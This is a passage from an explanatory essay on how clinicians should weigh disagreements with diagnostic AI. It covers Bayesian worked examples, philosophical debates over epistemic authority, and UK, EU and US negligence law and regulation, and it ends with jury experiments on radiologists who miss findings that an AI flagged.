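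Information that only the clinician has can matter even more, because it can move a patient from one column of the table to the other. A doctor who flags a mole that the AI has cleared is probably wrong if the patient belongs to the 1 percent group. But if the patient's history puts them in the 50 percent group, the chance of disease is 46 percent, and the AI's better record isn't a good enough reason to send them home. If that history was already why the mole looked suspicious, though, the doctor shouldn't count it again as separate evidence that the suspicion was right.

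Doctors won't do this calculation at the bedside. A simpler method is to average the two views. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and then rescales the sums. In the 1 percent group, the AI's flag alone would imply a 15 percent chance of disease, and the clinician's reading alone would imply about 0.2 percent. Averaging them gives about 8 percent, twice the correct figure. In the 50 percent group, averaging gives 56 percent instead of the correct 80. Averaging treats the readings as competing estimates, although each also contains evidence that the other lacks.

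### What an authority's word replaces

The calculation treats the AI's flag as one piece of evidence among others. A senior's advice normally has a stronger effect, which philosophers describe as epistemic authority. In *Epistemic Authority, Testimony and the Transmission of Knowledge*, Keren (2007) holds that to trust a speaker is to treat their opinion as a preemptive reason, one that replaces other evidence. A trainee who accepts a consultant's diagnosis in this way stops weighing the scan for themselves. By contrast, a doctor weighs a positive blood test together with the patient's history and symptoms, however good the test is.

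Keren's later article *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* adds that an authority's opinion makes it irresponsible to rely on one's own weighing of the evidence. It distinguishes asking for trust from offering evidence by what the speaker can reasonably complain about afterwards. Someone who says "trust me" can't then criticise the listener for not considering everything else, whereas someone who merely supplies good evidence can. By this test, a manufacturer that tells doctors to consider an AI's output alongside all other clinical information is offering evidence, even if its advertising implies that the AI is an authority.

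The main argument for giving an AI that authority is that if it is right more often than the doctor, the doctor will do best by adopting its verdict outright, because mixing in their own judgment can only lower their accuracy. In the worked example, following the AI in every disagreement does give the most correct answers if half the patients have the disease and every error counts the same. If 1 percent have it, following the AI gives 95 percent correct answers, whereas diagnosing the disease only when both the AI and the clinician flag it gives 99 percent, so the less accurate clinician still adds something. However, this joint rule misses 28 of every 100 patients with the disease, while the AI alone misses 10, and declaring every patient healthy would also be right 99 percent of the time.

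Lange rejects full replacement for other reasons. An AI's good record can lead users to assume that its output already accounts for everything they know, and opaque software gives no sign of uncertainty that might warn them it doesn't. A doctor who gives up their own reasons may also get none from the AI to replace them. Lange therefore wants an AI's output to add to the user's reasons without replacing them. He thinks few current systems deserve even default deference, though narrow imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

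Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI cannot be an expert because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. In their view, expertise and full authority can belong to a hybrid, formed when a person successfully makes the AI part of their own thinking. According to a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich, the AI alone can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to a related argument by claiming that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that the categories of instrument and expert may overlap.

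This dispute matters less than it seems to, because evidence can outweigh a doctor's opinion without having any authority over it. In the 50 percent group, the chance of disease is still 80 percent when the AI flags a case and the clinician disagrees. Whether the flag outweighs the clinician's reading or replaces it matters when the clinician learns something new, such as that an old scan shows the same bright spot. The reading and the old scan together can then outweigh the flag, but they can't be combined if the flag has already replaced the reading.

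### A clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues want to drop the question of authority, and explain why using their example of a patient with a lung clot and chronic kidney disease. Up to 30 percent of patients with an untreated acute lung clot can die, but studies suggest that small clots in small arteries don't always need treatment, especially when the patient is prone to bleeding. Under the guidelines, the doctor decides. PE-TER, an imaginary AI system, recommends full-dose blood thinners. In the example, it has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of blood thinners after bad experiences with them.

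Pozzi and colleagues argue that deferring, overruling and calling a second physician under the rule of disagreement all rest on four mistaken assumptions: that disagreements must always be resolved, that an epistemic authority should resolve them, that agreement is unproblematic, and that the clinician and the AI become opponents when they disagree. They point out that good colleagues disagree all the time. Dr Parker might respond to PE-TER by prescribing a short course of blood thinners, which is neither what it recommended nor what she had planned. She could also repeat a test, look for more evidence or adjust a dose.

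They then sort disagreements by their source. Some are about evidence. For example, PE-TER may have relied mainly on the CT scan, while Dr Parker has also seen and spoken to the patient. Others are about how to weigh what is known. Both may take the earlier bleeding into account and still differ over how much risk of another bleed is acceptable. A third kind is about values. Both are cautious, but PE-TER's advice guards against the clot and Dr Parker's against the bleed. The patient may also care about other things, such as understanding the illness and being heard.

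The more accurate adviser need not be the senior one. A better record at detecting clots is relevant to a disagreement about what the scan shows, but it is little help in deciding how a particular patient should trade the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed.

Sorting disagreements this way is difficult in practice. Dr Parker can't tell from PE-TER's recommendation whether the system left out the bleeding history or included it but gave it little weight, and Pozzi and colleagues accept that this becomes harder to tell as systems take in more types of evidence. If the software allows it, she could remove the history from the input and see whether the recommendation changes. Otherwise she may have to treat the patient without knowing which kind of disagreement she has with the system.

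A compromise between two views also needs a clinical reason. A short course of blood thinners carries some risk of bleeding and protects less than the full course. It makes sense if PE-TER's output has changed Dr Parker's estimate of the danger from the clot. If she chooses it only because it lies between the two views, the patient could end up worse off than under either original plan.

### Guidance without a fixed answer

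Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should have no standard protocol for all disagreements with AI, because the causes vary too much and both sides may be wrong, or right for different reasons. They ask clinicians to take the AI's information into account depending on the context, the patient's condition, and their own knowledge and confidence. This advice is open to the same complaint they make about rules for overruling, since "depending on context" gives a doctor no more guidance than "when necessary".

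A disagreement is also harder to leave open on a ward than in theory. Dr Parker can stay unsure whether PE-TER was right, and can write that in the notes, but must still decide tonight whether to give the patient the drug. If no one has settled beforehand how to decide when time runs out, the decision will depend on how tired or confident the doctor is.

The paper's objection is strongest against a protocol that dictates the answer. A protocol can accommodate most of the paper's points if it instead sets out steps for reaching a decision. It could have the doctor record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, check whether both had the same facts, consider how common the condition is in similar patients, and ask the patient about any trade-off between risks. The paper's three kinds of disagreement would make a usable checklist.

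A protocol can require an action without giving the AI authority over anyone's beliefs. Keren notes that a practical authority can create new reasons to act, as a law requiring everyone to drive on the left does. An epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons that already exist. A hospital can therefore require a repeat scan after every AI flag while leaving its doctors free to believe that most flags are false.

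Such an order still involves a trade-off between missed diagnoses and extra tests. In the 1 percent group, a hospital that tests everyone flagged by either reader will find 98 of every 100 patients with the disease, compared with 90 if it tests only those whom the AI flags. But it will test about 1,530 people out of 10,000 instead of 585. Whether eight more diagnoses justify some 950 more tests depends on the disease and the test, and can't be decided from accuracy figures. The hospital can make this decision in advance, with more time and information than the doctor has during a night shift.

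### How accurate the systems are now

Pozzi and colleagues also doubt the premise of the deference argument. They say claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated and don't reflect what the systems can do in practice. Some of the older evidence was thin. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of 15 cases in which software correctly distinguished radiation damage from returning brain tumours in 12, while two neuroradiologists got 7 and 8 right.

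In diagnosis, it has become harder to doubt that AI can be the more accurate adviser. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of clinical experts. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It diagnosed 83 percent of them, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). If both figures describe the same comparison, the physicians got fewer than 42 percent right. International Business Times UK's account of the peer-reviewed study, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), adds that the system chose tests with lower estimated costs.

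A gap that large is a good reason for a generalist with a baffling case to take the system's diagnosis very seriously, but a weaker reason for a specialist working in their own field, since the study compared the system with generalists. The study was also a simulation, so the physicians could not examine a patient and notice what the written case left out. And because the cases were complex, it provides little evidence of how often the system would suggest a rare disease to someone with a common one. In an ordinary clinic, where few patients have rare diseases, that rate would determine how many of the system's surprising diagnoses were correct, just as false alarms did in the 1 percent group.

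The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. Researchers could compare Dr Parker with PE-TER by counting clots and bleeds among their patients, but to say which did better, they would first have to decide how many bleeds are as bad as one fatal clot.

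## What law and professional rules say about disagreement

A hospital writing a protocol can weigh missed diagnoses against extra tests across thousands of patients, but a court hearing a negligence claim looks at one patient, after the harm, and decides whether the clinician took reasonable care. The AI's accuracy is relevant to that decision but doesn't determine it, because whether a doctor took reasonable care is a separate question from whether the doctor was right.

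### One recommendation, eight outcomes

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI to help set chemotherapy doses. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, add specific doses to the example. The standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks, and the AI recommends either that or 4,500 mg. The physician then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

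Price and colleagues start from a rule of American law. As Radiology Business' *How radiologists can avoid malpractice lawsuits when using AI* summarises it, providers are liable only if they fail to follow the standard of care and injure the patient as a result. If one of the two doses is right for this patient, and a physician who rejects one gives the other, the rule produces eight outcomes.

| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | Harm? | Negligence likely? |
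|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | No | No, since nobody was harmed |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | No | No, since nobody was harmed |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | No | No |

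Negligence is likely in only two of the eight outcomes, and in both the physician gave non-standard care that harmed the patient. The AI's advice doesn't change this. A physician who gives 4,500 mg because the AI recommended it is as likely to be found negligent as one who chose that dose unaided. Giving 900 mg is safe for the physician whatever the AI advised.

Two other outcomes leave a harmed patient without a good claim against the physician. In one, a false confirmation, the AI and the physician both favour a standard dose that is wrong for her. In the other, the physician rejects an unusual dose that would have helped. MedTech Dive reports that Price and colleagues worry doctors may therefore use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, and so lose the benefit of a system that outperforms them. According to HealthExec, the researchers expected courts to accept an AI's advice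 as a defence for departing from standard care well before holding physicians liable for rejecting such advice. Jurors may already hold views that the law has yet to adopt, since participants in the experiment by Tobia and colleagues did not treat rejecting non-standard advice as the safer choice.

The table works for treatments with one recognised standard, but many disagreements don't involve one. Guidelines leave the treatment of a small lung clot to the doctor, so when Dr Parker prefers monitoring and PE-TER recommends blood thinners, both may count as standard care. In diagnosis, the standard covers how carefully a doctor reads a scan rather than what the doctor concludes, so a doctor who misses a faint bleed is not necessarily negligent.

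However, a flag from the software changes the doctor's legal position. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that English courts take account of any relevant knowledge a defendant has beyond the ordinary. On that principle, a court would ask what a careful doctor does after learning that software has flagged a possible bleed, not whether a careful doctor could have missed it unaided. The court would probably expect the doctor at least to look at the flagged area again.

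### Overruling the AI correctly

In two rows of the table, the physician rejects bad advice and the patient comes to no harm. Nobody sues in such cases, so courts see overruled recommendations only when overruling them went badly. A hospital that learns about disagreements only from complaints and incident reports has the same skewed view.

To show that a doctor was right to dismiss a software flag on a head CT, the record would need to include the software's output and version, the doctor's own reading and its time, and the reason for the dismissal, such as an identical bright spot on a scan from two years earlier. It would also need the later outcome, such as a clear repeat scan. The outcome is the hardest to collect because a patient who stays well has little reason to come back. Without it, the record can show that the decision was reasonable but not that it was correct. A reasonable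 decision is enough for a defence in court, but a hospital also needs outcomes to know how often its doctors are right to overrule the software.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, asks organisations to record how clinicians considered AI outputs and "any reasons for following or overriding" them. The Medical Protection Society, which advises and defends doctors, offers members a framework called RECORDS that covers the clinical rationale, the AI's role and the clinician's decision. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians who use a chatbot document why they used it, what they typed, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with the answer.

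NHS Resolution asks clinicians for reasons both when they follow the AI and when they overrule it. This matters because if a hospital required a written reason only for overruling, following the AI would become the easier choice at the end of a long shift, and the AI would in effect have the senior role. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly advises clinicians to record a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the system produced it.

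### When following or overruling becomes careless

The *Bolam* test protects English doctors who act as a responsible body of medical opinion would. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney HA* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. *Bolitho* could matter a good deal for AI, because it allows a court to find that a whole profession has been too slow to adopt a better method.

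In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied these principles to AI in a legal statement, which is not itself law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce as backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement says that reasonable care will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". According to Clyde & Co, it gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use an AI that is effective at finding tumours, and who may face criticism, especially if the refusal does not withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who has the AI's output and ignores it would seem to have even less excuse.

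But a duty to consider an AI's output doesn't oblige a doctor to follow it. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks doctors who decline to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician are not negligent unless several other conditions hold. Such a machine may not outperform the particular doctor accused of negligence, and good results across a population don't show that its recommendation for a given patient was better than the doctor's decision.

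Under Berz's proposal, a clinician can have a duty to follow an AI only if its use was lawful and suited to the patient, which requires regulatory approval and a case within the tool's intended scope. A body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, must also have endorsed the tool, and the clinician must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced the recommendation. Even then, departing from the recommendation is not automatically negligent, but the clinician must give a clinical reason. Berz says that "mere unease" would not be enough to justify declining to use an endorsed tool at all, whereas evidence of bias or a patient unlike those the tool was designed for might be. The same reasons would presumably serve a doctor who used the tool and rejected its output.

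Berz also considers a clinician who follows a mistaken AI recommendation. In her example, software for detecting early neurological tumours misses a brain tumour, the doctor investigates no further, and the harm becomes irreversible. If NICE had recommended the software, the doctor would at first sight have acted reasonably. That protection is weaker if the doctor used the software outside its intended scope, or if nobody had validated it for similar patients. A saliency map that highlights an area inconsistent with the diagnosis should also prompt further tests. When a patient's life is at stake and the doctor cannot discern the reason for the software's output, the doctor may have to investigate by conventional means. If those tests agree with the AI, relying on it is reasonable even if it is opaque.

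An AI's opacity therefore weakens the legal position of a doctor who follows it and strengthens that of one who overrules it. Under this scheme, a doctor could ignore an accurate but unexplained warning without breaching any duty to follow it, even if the patient died as a result. Berz accepts this because she thinks the law cannot require doctors to follow advice that nobody can properly evaluate, and because good average results may hide worse care for groups that rarely appear in the training data.

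Berz also responds to the comparison with prescription drugs, arguing that a doctor who knows little about a drug trial can still rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, while current approval of AI offers no comparable assurance. This argument concerns testing rather than explanation, so if regulators came to test AI as strictly as drugs, it would be harder to insist that doctors also need an explanation of each output.

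Berz discusses systems that find patterns in medical data and leaves out generative models. A language model can easily supply a clinical explanation, so it might appear to satisfy her last condition even when it is wrong. Endorsement would be a greater obstacle for a general-purpose chatbot, since NICE evaluates particular tools for particular uses.

A patient who proves that a doctor was careless must also prove that the carelessness probably caused the harm. Clyde & Co point out that if the doctor never used the AI, it may be hard to reconstruct what the software would have produced. This is easier if the doctor used the AI and disagreed with it, provided that somebody saved the output, but the patient still has to show that acting on the output would have helped. For example, a doctor who carelessly dismissed an AI warning of a bleed would not be liable for the patient's death if the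 bleed was already too large to treat.

English law may also require the doctor to tell the patient about the disagreement. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors have had to disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. Berz cites an earlier case in which a 1–2 percent risk of paralysis from surgery had to be disclosed. In the previous section's worked example, a patient whom the AI flagged but the clinician would have cleared had a 4 percent chance of disease. If the disease were a bleed in the skull, many patients would want to know about that chance before going home. The court cases concern the risks of treatment, so how they apply to a doubtful diagnosis is less certain, but the GMC also tells doctors in its guidance to explain diagnostic uncertainty.

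### Legal counterparts of the three roles

If a trainee reads a scan carelessly, the patient can seek compensation from several parties. The trainee owes the patient a duty of care, and Berz explains that courts apply an objective standard partly to avoid adjusting it to each defendant's experience. The employer is vicariously liable, so it must pay for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. The supervisor may be liable for careless delegation or checking.

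An AI in the junior role has no such personal duty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports the taskforce's conclusion that an AI has no legal personhood and so cannot be liable. It also cannot commit the negligent act for which an employer would be vicariously liable. The employer is still liable for staff who use the AI negligently, which directs attention to the clinician who was supposed to check the AI.

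Hospitals have their own duties, which partly fill the gap. An NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, which it cannot hand over to someone else. According to Clyde & Co, a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI was defective. American patients can sue hospitals for corporate negligence, one of the claims listed in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*.

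These rules help determine who pays, but they don't give a clinician a supervisor's powers over the software. A consultant can question a trainee, restrict their work or report them to the General Medical Council (GMC), but a doctor in an emergency department usually can't change the software's threshold or withdraw it from use. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* recognises that many doctors have no part in developing or buying these tools, and expects the developers, employers or doctors who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work.

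Using AI for a second opinion is most comparable to relying on a specialist. A doctor who reasonably follows a neurologist's advice is not negligent merely because the advice was wrong, and the patient can instead sue the neurologist, who has their own duty of care. If the wrong advice came from an AI, the doctor has the same defence, but there is no specialist to sue, and Clyde & Co suggest that the patient may need to bring a claim against the developer or supplier.

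Under current British law, that claim may fail. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but courts may not regard software on its own as a product. Clyde & Co think that radiology equipment with embedded AI might qualify, but a chatbot might not. In New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, the Medical Protection Society warns that clinicians could therefore bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system. A court should still dismiss a claim against a doctor who took reasonable care, but a patient who cannot sue the developer has a strong reason to allege that the doctor should have overruled the AI.

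In law, an AI in the senior role most closely resembles a clinical guideline rather than a senior doctor. Berz writes that following NICE guidance is ordinarily strong evidence of reasonable practice, and that a court may find a clinician who departs from it without explanation in breach of duty. Under the senior role, clinicians likewise follow the AI's recommendation unless they can explain why they departed from it. Berz's proposal would give an endorsed and interpretable AI a standing similar to that of NICE guidance.

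However, a guideline recommends a treatment for a type of patient, and doctors can read and criticise the committee's reasons. When NICE endorses an AI tool, it has evaluated the tool's general performance, but not whether a bright spot on one 74-year-old woman's scan is blood. NICE's endorsement therefore supports a single output less than a guideline supports the treatment it recommends.

British bodies mostly compare AI with a test or device. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to check an AI's results "as with any other test or result" before making a decision. The General Medical Council likewise expects doctors to apply their professional judgement to AI as they do to other medical devices. This comparison does not assign professional duties to software. A blood analyser has no such duties either, though the laboratory and manufacturer may have to answer for it.

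The comparison is less apt when an AI recommends a treatment, because a blood result leaves the doctor to decide what to do about it. Blood results are also checked differently. A doctor who doubts one can send another sample, but looking at the same head CT again relies on the skill that the software is meant to supplement. A later scan or another reader would be a better check. NHS Resolution asks organisations to ensure that clinicians can interpret an AI's recommendations, but a clinician may be able to interpret a recommendation without having an independent way to test it.

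### What regulators and legislators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Medical devices that need an outside body's approval count as high-risk. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The article does not specify when a clinician should overrule an AI, and Pozzi and colleagues criticized rules of this kind for that omission.

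Hospitals will also have to wait for these obligations to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were due to apply from August 2027, but on 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

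The EU's new product liability directive takes effect sooner. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If a manufacturer fails to produce evidence that a court has ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else contributed to the harm, such as a doctor who should have overruled the software.

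A wrong output does not by itself prove a defect, though. Berz notes that even validated systems produce false positives and false negatives. If a manufacturer openly discloses that its tool misses 10 percent of bleeds, a patient whose bleed is missed may therefore have no claim against the manufacturer or against a doctor who reasonably relied on the tool.

Britain has not followed the directive. Clyde & Co report that the Law Commission is reviewing whether the definition of a product should include software. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) contains the commission's recommendations, and the government has not yet set out its response. At an earlier meeting, the commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption (National AI Commission minutes).

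In the United States, the FDA's 2026 guidance exempts some software partly because professionals can review the basis of its recommendations, but the guidance does not cover what a doctor should do after reviewing a recommendation and disagreeing with it. Whether the doctor's choice was negligent depends on malpractice law, which is mostly state law.

The AMA's 2019 policy is that liability should fall on those best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. If someone mandates the use of a system and the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk, the AMA wants whoever issued it to be liable. The policy would therefore place liability on a hospital that gave an AI the senior role by ordering its doctors to follow it. In its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI, the World Health Organization takes the broader position that humans should remain in full control of medical decisions.

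Medical regulators generally hold the doctor accountable for the decision but don't specify how much weight to give the AI's recommendation. The General Medical Council says that doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* makes doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. Doctors are therefore responsible whether they follow an AI or overrule it, and could not answer a complaint simply by saying that the software had recommended the treatment.

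The British Medical Association's *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare* also demands that doctors be able to challenge AI decisions and that developers be accountable for their products. The Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) asks how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI's recommendation, and finds only limited guidance for users in the UK. British doctors must therefore answer for their decisions with little official help in making them.

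### What courts may infer from missing records

Records of disagreements help hospitals learn, and their absence can affect a lawsuit. Berz argues that courts may draw inferences against a party that failed to keep evidence within its control. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court viewed a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, by contrast, the defendant had no duty to preserve a call log, and the court refused to draw an inference from its absence.

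By analogy, a patient would have a good argument if a hospital failed in a duty to keep the AI's outputs and the missing material was of the kind the duty was meant to preserve. The patient would still bear the burden of proof, but the court could more readily accept the patient's account of what the software showed or how the doctor dealt with it. Berz thinks a hospital should not benefit from the opacity of a system it chose to use.

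Her argument is stronger for some records than for others. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. However, the amending regulation postponed this duty along with Article 14, and the Act does not apply in Britain. Six months is also short for medical litigation, because NHS Resolution warns that harm involving some AI tools may not become apparent for several years.

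Doctors have a professional duty to keep clinical notes. A doctor who dismissed a flag without writing down why has left out something that duty covers, whereas a supplier that deleted the software's intermediate outputs may not have breached any duty. Under the reasoning in *Shawe-Lincoln*, a court would more readily draw the adverse inference against the doctor's side. Hospitals can partly correct this imbalance by requiring suppliers to preserve logs and by following NHS Resolution's advice to record which version of each tool was in use at a given time.

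Berz also considers how hospitals might handle disagreements before they become lawsuits. One option is to escalate high-stakes cases automatically to a human reviewer, particularly if the AI reports low confidence or high risk. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement but depends partly on the AI's confidence, so a case might go unreviewed if the AI was confident, even if the clinician firmly disagreed with it. She also suggests standing panels of specialists in medicine, data science, law and ethics. They could examine recurring disagreements and revise a protocol, but they would be too slow to help a patient with a suspected bleed.

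### Complaints and claims without a ruling

A clinician's disagreement with an AI was not the deciding issue in any known malpractice judgment or disciplinary ruling. Berz bases her argument on older cases about other matters, and NHS Resolution says that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment involving AI. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few AI liability cases of any kind have reached the courts.

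However, regulators have started to receive complaints about AI use. HSJ (2026), a publication for health service managers, reports that the GMC received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI, and six more in the first half of 2026. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at an early stage and investigated the other two, with one investigation still open in July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026, and opened a full investigation into one of the five. Complaints about inappropriate use may not involve disagreement with the AI, since the professional may instead have trusted it too much.

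*Augmentation or erosion?* cites an opinion article from September 2026 in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in harm to a patient. These claims may not set a precedent, because the parties can settle before a judge rules.

The first rulings may also differ between countries because different people will judge the clinician. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American courts commonly ask lay jurors to choose between experts hired by the two sides. German judges appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether the doctor was negligent. A doctor who overruled an AI might therefore have to persuade laypeople in the United States and a fellow physician in Germany.

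## Experiments on how jurors and experts assign blame

Courts have yet to rule on a disagreement between a clinician and an AI, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to the kinds of people who would judge real ones. Participants read a short vignette describing a patient, the AI's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the harm that followed, then judge the clinician. Each group reads a version that differs in one or two details, so the researchers can trace differences in judgment to those details. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice claims settle before trial, but that the likely verdict still affects the negotiations. Jurors' views therefore matter even in claims that settle.

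### A missed bleed with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested a case much like the head CT. Their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, had 1,334 US participants. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. In the lung cancer case, the mistake delayed treatment and the patient died, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

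The researchers asked participants whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who answered no.

| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
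| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the bleed, 50.0 percent of participants sided against the radiologist, compared with 56.3 percent when no AI was used, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). When the AI found the bleed, the share siding against the radiologist was almost 17 percentage points higher than without AI. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

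Some penalty is reasonable, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again that a radiologist without AI would not have had. It also suggests that the bleed was visible on the scan. But Bernstein thinks that people also tend to assume that AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and the effect of disclosing error rates partly supports this. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case fell to a level not significantly different from the result without AI.

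That error rate may still have led participants to overestimate how strong a warning the flag was, because the rate covers all of the AI's flags, including those on scans that the radiologist also finds abnormal. With the sensitivities and specificities from the earlier worked example, and assuming independent errors, an AI whose flags are wrong half the time would be right in only about 18 percent of the cases where it flags a scan that the clinician would clear. A radiologist who dismissed such flags would usually be right, but the radiologist in the case that participants read about was wrong.

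The other error rate is harder to interpret. Bernstein's team suggest that reminding jurors of the AI's imperfection makes them less likely to fault the radiologist for a perceptual error. But an error rate of 1 percent also makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants may have concluded that the radiologist was entitled to feel reassured, or that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see. The rate can also be misleading, because if one scan in a hundred shows a bleed, software that cleared every scan would be wrong in 1 percent of its all-clears.

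Disclosure had less effect in the lung cancer case, lowering the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 7 points when the AI had missed the cancer and 6 when it had found it. The researchers suggest this may be because participants saw the diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity. The researchers tested only one value of each error rate. Evidence that only 5 percent of an AI's flags were false alarms might well hurt the defense of a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag.

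### Reading the scan before the flag appears

In March 2026, Bernstein and several of the same colleagues published a follow-up in *Nature Health* on whether it matters when the radiologist reads the scan. An earlier version, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms, and doctors want to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a stroke drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

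In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag and reached the same conclusion each time. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) who read the second. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0002). The researchers had first told all participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

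The result for two readings is close to the 56.3 percent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment without AI, although the two figures come from different groups of participants. Carey makes this comparison in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* but also describes participants as penalising doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" an AI finding. That can't be right, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions. Participants may instead have seen the extra reading as evidence of care, since a doctor who has already formed a view and then looks again seems to take the warning more seriously than one who dismisses it after a single look, which can seem hasty.

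The experiment doesn't show whether the number of readings or their order made the difference. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, could have separated the two. The experiment also didn't test whether two readings help a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's recommendation may also protect a physician in court, though it takes more reading time. Kempt and Nagel, as well as Rosenbacke and colleagues, recommended this order for other reasons. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself whether the protection is worth the extra time.

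The American company vRad avoids a routine second reading. Carey reports that it runs its AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI's result and the report conflict, a second radiologist reviews the case and returns it to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This procedure is close to the rule of disagreement and also leaves a record that the first radiologist read the scan independently of the AI.

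### A chemotherapy dose judged by laypeople and physicians

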